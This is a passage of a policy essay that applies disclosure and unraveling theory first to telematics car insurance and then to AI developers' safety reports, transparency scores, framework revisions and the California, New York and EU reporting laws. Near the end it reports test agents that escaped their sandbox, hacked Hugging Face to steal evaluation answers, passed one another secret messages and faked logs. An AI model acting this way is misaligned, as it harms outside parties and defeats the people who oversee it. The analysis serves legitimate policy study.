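Jin and Vasserman argue that unraveling stopped at the start because drivers were reluctant to be monitored. Most safe drivers stayed in the unmonitored group, so refusing monitoring was weak evidence of bad driving.

In the researchers' model, drivers who joined the monitoring program were about 21% less risky than those who refused, leaving aside any effect of monitoring on their driving. If 15% of customers join, the refusers are, by a rough calculation, only about 3% riskier than the whole group was before. Refusal was therefore a weak sign of risk, and even an insurer that took it fully into account would have had little reason to charge refusers much more.

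Competition also protected drivers who refused monitoring. Drivers must buy liability insurance, so a monopolist could have raised premiums for unmonitored drivers until everyone agreed to monitoring. This insurer's customers could switch to other insurers, and until the second half of 2016 no rival in the three Midwestern states offered monitoring. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and Vasserman (2019) conclude that price competition limited the firm's "ability to coerce drivers into monitoring".

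The 2021 version calculates the prices that would have earned the insurer the most. The insurer would have given drivers 22.1% off for joining and charged them 2.7% more for refusing. On a $380 premium, a driver who joined would pay $296 and one who refused would pay $390. Only $10 of that $94 difference would be an increase over the old price.

In practice the insurer added no surcharge, which Jin and Vasserman say was mainly to satisfy state regulators who disliked price increases. The conclusion that reluctance and competition were enough to protect refusers therefore comes from the model, and the unchanged price does not prove it.

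Jin and Vasserman have also reworded their abstract. The July 2021 version describes obstacles to joining as "preventing the unmonitored pool from unraveling". The version that the EconPapers catalog carried in January 2026 drops that phrase and describes the obstacles as limiting how much the insurer could profit later from what it had learned. The findings on safety are the same in both.

### What sharing the data would do

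An insurer can recover part of the initial discount because only it knows what the monitoring found. Jin and Vasserman's 2019 version gives the example of a driver whom every insurer would charge $100. Monitoring then shows one insurer that she is 30% safer than they all thought. That insurer can keep her with a discount far below $30, because its rivals do not know how safe she is. If it had to give them her data, they could offer her a better price, and it would have less reason to offer drivers the initial discount.

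Jin and Vasserman simulated such a rule:

| | Observed prices | Most profitable prices | Data shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Surcharge for refusing | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Monitored drivers, as a share of the whole market | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Consumers' gain over observed prices, per driver per year | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

The paper's text gives the surcharge under data sharing as 0.8% instead of 1.6%. With either figure, refusing monitoring would cost drivers less under data sharing than at the most profitable prices, mostly because the discount would be smaller.

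Jin and Vasserman conclude that sharing the data would reduce monitoring and leave consumers worse off. This is true compared with the most profitable prices, which the insurer was not charging. Compared with the prices it did charge, the simulation shows slightly more monitoring and a small gain for consumers. The simulation also assumes that rivals have no monitoring programs. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise modeled on patents, in which an insurer would keep the data to itself for a short period and then have to share them.

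### Discount or penalty

An insurer can charge drivers more for refusing monitoring without announcing a penalty. Suppose half of its customers cost it $300 every six months and the other half cost it $460, and it charges only what it expects to pay out. Without monitoring, it can't tell them apart, so everyone pays $380. If the safer half accept monitoring and it shows that they are safer, they pay $300 and those who refuse pay $460. The insurer can advertise a 35% discount for monitoring, but drivers who refuse now pay 21% more than before.

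A program offers a discount for disclosure if drivers who join pay less and those who refuse pay what they would have paid without the program. It imposes a penalty for silence if refusers pay more than that. The cost of silence, which is the gap between what refusers and joiners pay, can be the same in both cases. By this test, the insurer in the study offered a real discount in 2012–16.

Enrollment has grown since 2014, when monitoring covered less than 4% of the market, according to an estimate cited by Jin and Vasserman. The market research firm J.D. Power (2022) put participation at 16% of customers, double the share in 2016. J.D. Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) reports participation of 20% among all customers, 30% among recent shoppers and 34% among those buying from a new insurer.

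Many of the 80% of drivers who are not monitored may never have been offered a usage-based policy. Insurance Journal (2026), citing J.D. Power, reported that only 17% of insurers offered one to shoppers. This makes it harder for an insurer to infer anything about a driver from a missing monitoring record.

In July 2026, California lawmakers were still deciding whether to pass Assembly Bill 311, which would let insurers monitor driving in return for possible discounts (CalMatters, *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data*, 2026). The state's Insurance Department and consumer and privacy advocates opposed the bill.

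It is unclear whether refusing monitoring now raises a driver's premium or prevents her from getting a quote. Enrollment figures do not show what insurers charge drivers who decline, or which drivers they turn away. Finding out would require prices for comparable drivers with and without monitoring, and some estimate of what those who refuse would pay if the programs did not exist. There is therefore no good evidence that the discount has become a general penalty, but the 2012–16 data do not rule it out.

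Two of the conditions that protected refusers have weakened. Insurers serving more than 60% of the market offered monitoring by 2017, so a driver who leaves one insurer to avoid monitoring may find it at the next. Refusal also becomes stronger evidence of high risk as more safe drivers join. If drivers who join remain 21% less risky than refusers, refusers are about 4% riskier than the average driver when 20% have joined, and about 12% riskier when half have.

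Insurers can also get driving data without asking the driver. The Zebra's *Is your car sharing your data with insurers?* (2026) reported that many vehicles share driving data with insurers, often without the driver's consent, and that the practice has led to lawsuits. The Miami Herald described a driver who found that the analytics company LexisNexis held 130 pages of data on his trips, including speeding, hard braking and fast acceleration. Several insurers had requested his information in the previous month.

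A rule against penalizing drivers who refuse to share a record of their driving would not help a driver whose insurer already has that record, because the insurer does not need to ask. An insurer that does need to ask can infer more from a refusal if it knows that the car keeps a record. In Dye's model, some people stay silent because they have no evidence to disclose, and the insurer would know that the car's owner is not one of them.

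## AI developers' voluntary safety reports

Most of the evidence about how dangerous an AI model is comes from documents that its developer chose to write. A system card, or model card, comes out with the model. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the danger from the models they have at a given date, and some let outside organizations examine internal evidence and publish conclusions. Until recently, no US law required developers to publish any of this, though many had promised to publish some of it.

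### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find faults, sharing information about risks, and publishing reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests. The companies also promised to guard against theft of their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

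Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the text did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without a report and not break its commitment. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

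At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to manage risks better, be more accountable and be sufficiently transparent to outsiders. The signatories included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Twelve developers have since published safety frameworks. Neither the commitments nor the frameworks include penalties for companies that break them.

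If unraveling were occurring, the developers with the best safety records would have published safety reports first, and by now only those with the worst records would not have published one.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the AIES conference on AI and ethics, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 signatories had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each one. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

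| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The overall average was 53%. (Adobe's listed score is probably a misprint, since the averages come out right only if it scored 50%.)

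A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it got no points for doing so. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

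Weight security had the lowest scores. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three scored 67%. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but with these scores the average cannot exceed 21%, so 17% must be correct. By contrast, every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

Companies that signed early scored higher, possibly because those with the strongest safety practices chose to sign first. But the White House may have approached the leading developers first, and those companies also had more staff to write reports. A single set of scores cannot show whether other companies later followed their example.

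### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers more than once for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers can get up to 100 points for disclosing how they built a model, what it can do, what risks it poses and how people use it, so safety is only part of the score. The table covers the 13 developers scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition as of early December 2026.

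| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all developers scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

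In 2024, a joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow received the highest score, 85, and the startup Adept received the lowest, 33.

The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that developers disclosed an average of 16.6 items each in these reports that had not been public before. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged and making some of the others stricter. They also added four developers, all of which scored below average.

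Nine developers appear in both 2024 and 2025. Their average score fell from 55 to 49, much less than the 17-point drop in the overall average. The gap between their highest and lowest scores grew from 34 points to 77. IBM and Writer disclosed much more than before, while the other seven scored lower. The new questions account for some of the lower scores, but some developers also stopped disclosing information. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta stopped giving the number of chips it used.

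Developers also became less willing to take part. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). One company that declined did not consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses, and a third was too busy.

The Index counts disclosures, not model safety, so it cannot show whether the safest developers disclosed the most. But if disclosure had unraveled, few developers would still have been withholding much by the third year. Instead, the field split between developers that disclosed a lot and developers that withheld a lot.

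The same developers disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 developers in 2025 published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues explain that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help injured customers sue. Buyers want more capable models and compare them by their capability scores, so a missing score looks bad.

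### Late and missing reports

Meta released its flagship Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta did publish a model card, which Wan and colleagues quote. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 long after people had begun using the model, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public promises. Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (September 2025) reported that civil society groups worried Google DeepMind was using a new way of releasing models that broke its commitments.

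Criticism is therefore the most easily documented consequence of not publishing a safety report. Lawmakers could embarrass Google but had no rule to enforce, and Meta's missing report contributed to its poor showing in the Index. There is no good evidence that either company lost customers as a result, and investors do not seem to have been put off either. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year when, as Wan and colleagues note, it was the world's most valuable private company. Investors had many other reasons to value OpenAI, so this does not prove that they ignore safety reports. A better test would compare sales or share prices after launches with and without a system card, but there are few such launches and they differ in many other ways.

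### Promises that change

A developer can also publish a commitment and later weaken it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. For each substantive change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned about it.

Developers clearly announced 36% of the changes to their commitments. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not what had changed, and for the remaining 30% they mentioned neither. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2 of its framework, while xAI has revised its framework four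 times without publishing an account of the changes.

Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and reviewed about a third of the results individually. No second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

In the guessing game described earlier, receivers saw that the sender had skipped. But a new safety framework looks complete, so a customer will not notice that a promise has been removed unless she compares it with the old one. If she does not notice, she cannot hold the omission against the developer.

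### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can look at evidence that a developer will not publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed such evidence at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

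METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But the report discloses at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

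Anthropic's redactions differ from ordinary silence because Anthropic let METR confirm that the evidence existed, so readers know there was something to disclose. They still cannot treat the redactions as a bad sign. Rapid progress worries people concerned about safety, but the methods behind it are also valuable to rivals, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to withhold the evidence whatever it implied about risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

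METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and had seen a private version of the report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Grossman's suspicious buyer would have read "not yet 2" as "very nearly 2".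 Readers who took it to mean well below 2 made the same kind of mistake as receivers in the guessing game.

### Models that only the developer uses

Developers publish least about the models they use for their own work. They normally publish a system card when they release a product, but they may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the developer's infrastructure. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could skew safety research or corrupt the training data of later models.

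Developers have disclosed some information about how they use AI in their own work. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of later versions. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and that staff using an early version reported becoming four times as productive on average. But these are isolated facts, and there is no standard way to report them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers also disclose how long internal models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tried to get a model past their own monitoring.

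Developers have reasons not to disclose this information. The share of computing power they devote to internal work could reveal their research plans, and news of a sharp increase could push rivals to speed up too. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade it. Disclosing that models work with little supervision could attract regulators' attention.

Unraveling puts little pressure on the developer to disclose here. No customer is deciding whether to buy the model, so there may be nobody who would pay less for it without a report. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, in which case a missing report would not make them suspicious.

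### Why disclosure did not unravel

There is no agreed scale for safety, so a buyer cannot rank one developer's results on biological weapons against another's on cyberattacks. Nine of the 13 developers in the 2025 Index published a list of the risks they had considered, but each chose which risks to include. Graham argues in *Disclosure Dilemmas* (2023) that disclosure policies depend on standardized information that people can compare. US financial reporting lacked such information when it began in the 1930s. It improved over decades as investors came to rely on it, accountants and auditors gained an interest in keeping it going, and successive crises led Congress to strengthen it.

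Developers also choose their own tests, and outsiders can rarely check the results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for a risk test. None of the 13 developers disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap could inflate its scores. Even when the results are sound, a developer that runs many tests can report only the most flattering ones, as Milgrom's salesman does.

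A developer that has not tested for a risk has no results to report, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has tested. Suppose they think that half of all developers, whether silent or disclosing, ran no test. Under the formula given earlier for senders without information, they would then rate a silent developer at 41 out of 100, not far below average. In Dye's model, senders lack information by chance, but a developer can choose whether to test. It has some reason not to, because a bad result may create legal liability and a good one may bring little benefit.

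Disclosure can hurt a developer even when the news is good. In its Index responses, Anthropic described information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google warned that details of its training data could help people poison it. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, give developers another reason not to disclose their training data. These reasons do not justify withholding everything. Eight developers, including Anthropic and Google, described in general terms how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues think this can do little or no harm to security.

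Most buyers have given developers little reason to bear these costs. In the 2025 Index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and may ask where the training data came from. Someone choosing a chatbot rarely has a use for that information. The pattern doesn't hold for every developer. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39.

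Wan and colleagues argue instead that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it, and less on incentives across the industry, because IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But the companies face different incentives. IBM advertises trustworthiness to business customers, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. A developer with a far more expensive model has more valuable secrets to lose. Developers also disclose the least about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most.

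### Reputation and peer pressure

Even without pressure from buyers, developers may publish because their peers do. The six highest scorers on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The five Forum members in the 2025 Index all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little benefit in reaching the top. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinated the disclosures.

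Direct questions also seem to prompt disclosure. By the end of 2024, eleven of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing that earned a point for weight security. A year later, eight of the 13 developers in the Index had disclosed their protections, some of them in response to the Index. The two groups only partly overlap, so the comparison is rough. But a developer asked a specific question has to answer or visibly decline, so its silence is easier to notice. Anthropic's decision to give METR access also suggests that reputation matters, since no law required it and the company must have known that METR might disagree with it.

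System cards have become a norm in that people notice when one is missing. British lawmakers could criticize Google for a late card because Google had promised one, and Google eventually published it. Expectations about what a card should contain are weaker. In the 2025 Index, Google and OpenAI earned no points for information about the models themselves, such as their size and architecture.

More recent cards are harder to interpret because they could reflect the law as easily as pressure from peers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a late-2026 project that turns developers' cards into trading cards for comparison, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By the time it appeared, California and the European Union had begun to require some safety reporting.

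## Safety reporting written into law in California, New York and the EU

California made much of this voluntary practice compulsory with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The RAISE Act's findings, in the New York State Senate's bill text, repeat this almost word for word.

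### From practice to duty

The California and New York laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

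| What developers did voluntarily | What a large developer must do under both laws |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year |
| Revised frameworks, often without clear notice | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Published system cards, sometimes late | Publish a report by the time of release, summarizing risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
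| Disclosed occasional facts about internal use | Send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Announced incidents when they chose to | Report critical safety incidents to the state |

A system card meets the disclosure requirement at release if it contains the required information, so a developer that already publishes a thorough card has little to add. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but at release they need to disclose only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

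The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets. Both laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details, but developers must keep the full version for five years and, as far as is safe, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers therefore know that information is missing, as they did with METR's review of Anthropic. SB 53 also bars developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

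New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, amendments signed in March 2026 brought its thresholds into line with California's. The Act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Large developers must register with the state, disclose their major owners and help pay for a new oversight office, which can add reporting requirements. New York also requires internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas California lets developers set their own reasonable schedule.

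New York's AI oversight office was still small in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November it had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

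### The EU's law and its optional code

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many more developers. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to regulators or business customers rather than the public.

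| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

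California and New York both shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act states these duties in general terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet them. Signing is optional, but developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and closely follows existing practice. Under this chapter, signers write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they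 release it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signers, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

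Fear of looking suspicious probably had little influence on companies' decisions about whether to sign the code. The Commission offered to focus on whether signers followed the code, while companies that didn't sign could expect more requests for information. It may also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta explained its refusal publicly. The company is still subject to the Act, and the Commission can demand its documents instead of guessing what they contain. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether Meta or xAI will be worse off for refusing.

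### A hack that California's law did not cover

A breach in the summer of 2026 was a serious test of SB 53's rules on incidents. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

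California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why it might not have in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

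When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it more likely that the fourth definition applied, but the report came out after the hearing. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to bring such facts to light. The EU code has a category that fits this case more closely. It gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear how far that duty covers models still in testing.

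The public therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate for only an 18-day period, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has an obvious interest in defending it, but outside auditors with a legal right of access would not have needed OpenAI's permission.

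At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her complaint was about missing information and is not evidence of violations. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework or a system card, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and the state will not begin publishing anonymized incident summaries until 2027.

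Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but add that California still has to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. So far the law has been better at making developers publish documents than at uncovering events they might prefer to hide. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the hack, and by early December he and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

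### The incentive to promise less

Both state laws let the attorney general seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, for example by skipping a test it promised to run. Each framework must cover ten topics, including theft of model weights and the risks of internal use. But according to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising little on each topic.

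The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how specific promises give critics more to accuse a company of than vague ones do. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

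SB 53's fine alone gives a company little reason to rewrite its framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest figure at which the law's fines apply, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $600 million. In the United States, bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits may matter more than the fine.

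Some evidence suggests that developers are promising less. In its coverage of the hack, KQED cited a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, that many were quietly retreating from safety commitments. Zhu also found that most substantive changes to safety frameworks weakened them. This evidence doesn't show that the law is responsible, because competition also gives developers a reason to promise less. A better test would compare framework revisions before and after January 2026 between developers covered by SB 53 and those that are not.

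A law could limit the incentive by setting minimum standards for tests and safeguards, but officials would then have to decide what good practice is while the technology keeps changing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

### Who pays for a mandate

On the 0-to-100 scale, a law that makes everyone disclose hurts only the senders with low scores. If disclosing takes 10 points off what a sender receives, senders with scores above 20 disclose voluntarily, and the rest stay silent and receive 10 each. The law changes nothing for those above 20, but those below 20 now receive their true score minus 10, which averages 0. The average for all senders falls from 42 to 40 because the senders who were silent now lose 10 points too.

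A developer that already publishes its results loses nothing when the law makes its rivals do the same, and it gains if the law slows them down. But it may hesitate to introduce a new kind of report if it expects that report to become compulsory too, because it couldn't then stop if the reporting proved too expensive. This concern is stronger in New York, where the oversight office can add publication requirements without a new law.

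OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, argued in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules would create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had just paid for similar safeguards itself, so it had a commercial reason to bind its rivals as well as direct experience of the danger, and we can't tell from its request which mattered more.

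Perault, writing for the venture capital firm a16z, argues against broad mandates in *AI Model Facts*. Large companies have lawyers and policy staff to prepare disclosures, while a startup may have neither and would have to divert money from its product. He proposes a short fact sheet with items such as a model's release date, supported languages and scores on standard tests. SB 53's requirements for smaller developers come close to this, and most startups never train a model large enough to fall under the law. His objection would be stronger if lawmakers lowered the thresholds or extended OpenAI's proposals to smaller companies.

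Perault also argues that many disclosure mandates violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more willing to accept required commercial disclosures when they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and report how their services might harm children, and another requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation. In the first case, it also held that these constitutional limits apply even when only the government receives the disclosure.

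A model's release date is factual, but an estimate of its catastrophic risk involves judgment. SB 53 is less exposed to legal challenge than some proposals because it requires developers to summarize assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. That may not protect it, since the content moderation law also required companies to describe policies they already had.

The case for a mandate is strongest where people outside the market bear the risk. In arguing against compulsory disclosure, Jovanovic weighed gains and losses to buyers and sellers. But the victims of a cyberattack or an AI-assisted biological weapon may be neither, and customers have little reason to demand disclosure on their behalf. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts that voluntary rules are quick to adopt, but warns against "a decade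 of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

### When reports should fall due

The state laws require a developer to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to outsiders. If a company starts using a model for its own research in January and releases it in October, the report isn't due until October. The model could cause harm or be stolen during those nine months. The models that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI. If a company never releases a model, it never has to publish a report on it.

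Because reports are tied to releases, staff must also finish them when the company is in the greatest hurry to launch. The rush could make the assessments worse, or the reporting requirement could give the company a reason to keep a model internal for longer. There is no good evidence that any developer has delayed a release to avoid a report, and the sales lost to a delay would usually cost far more than writing one.

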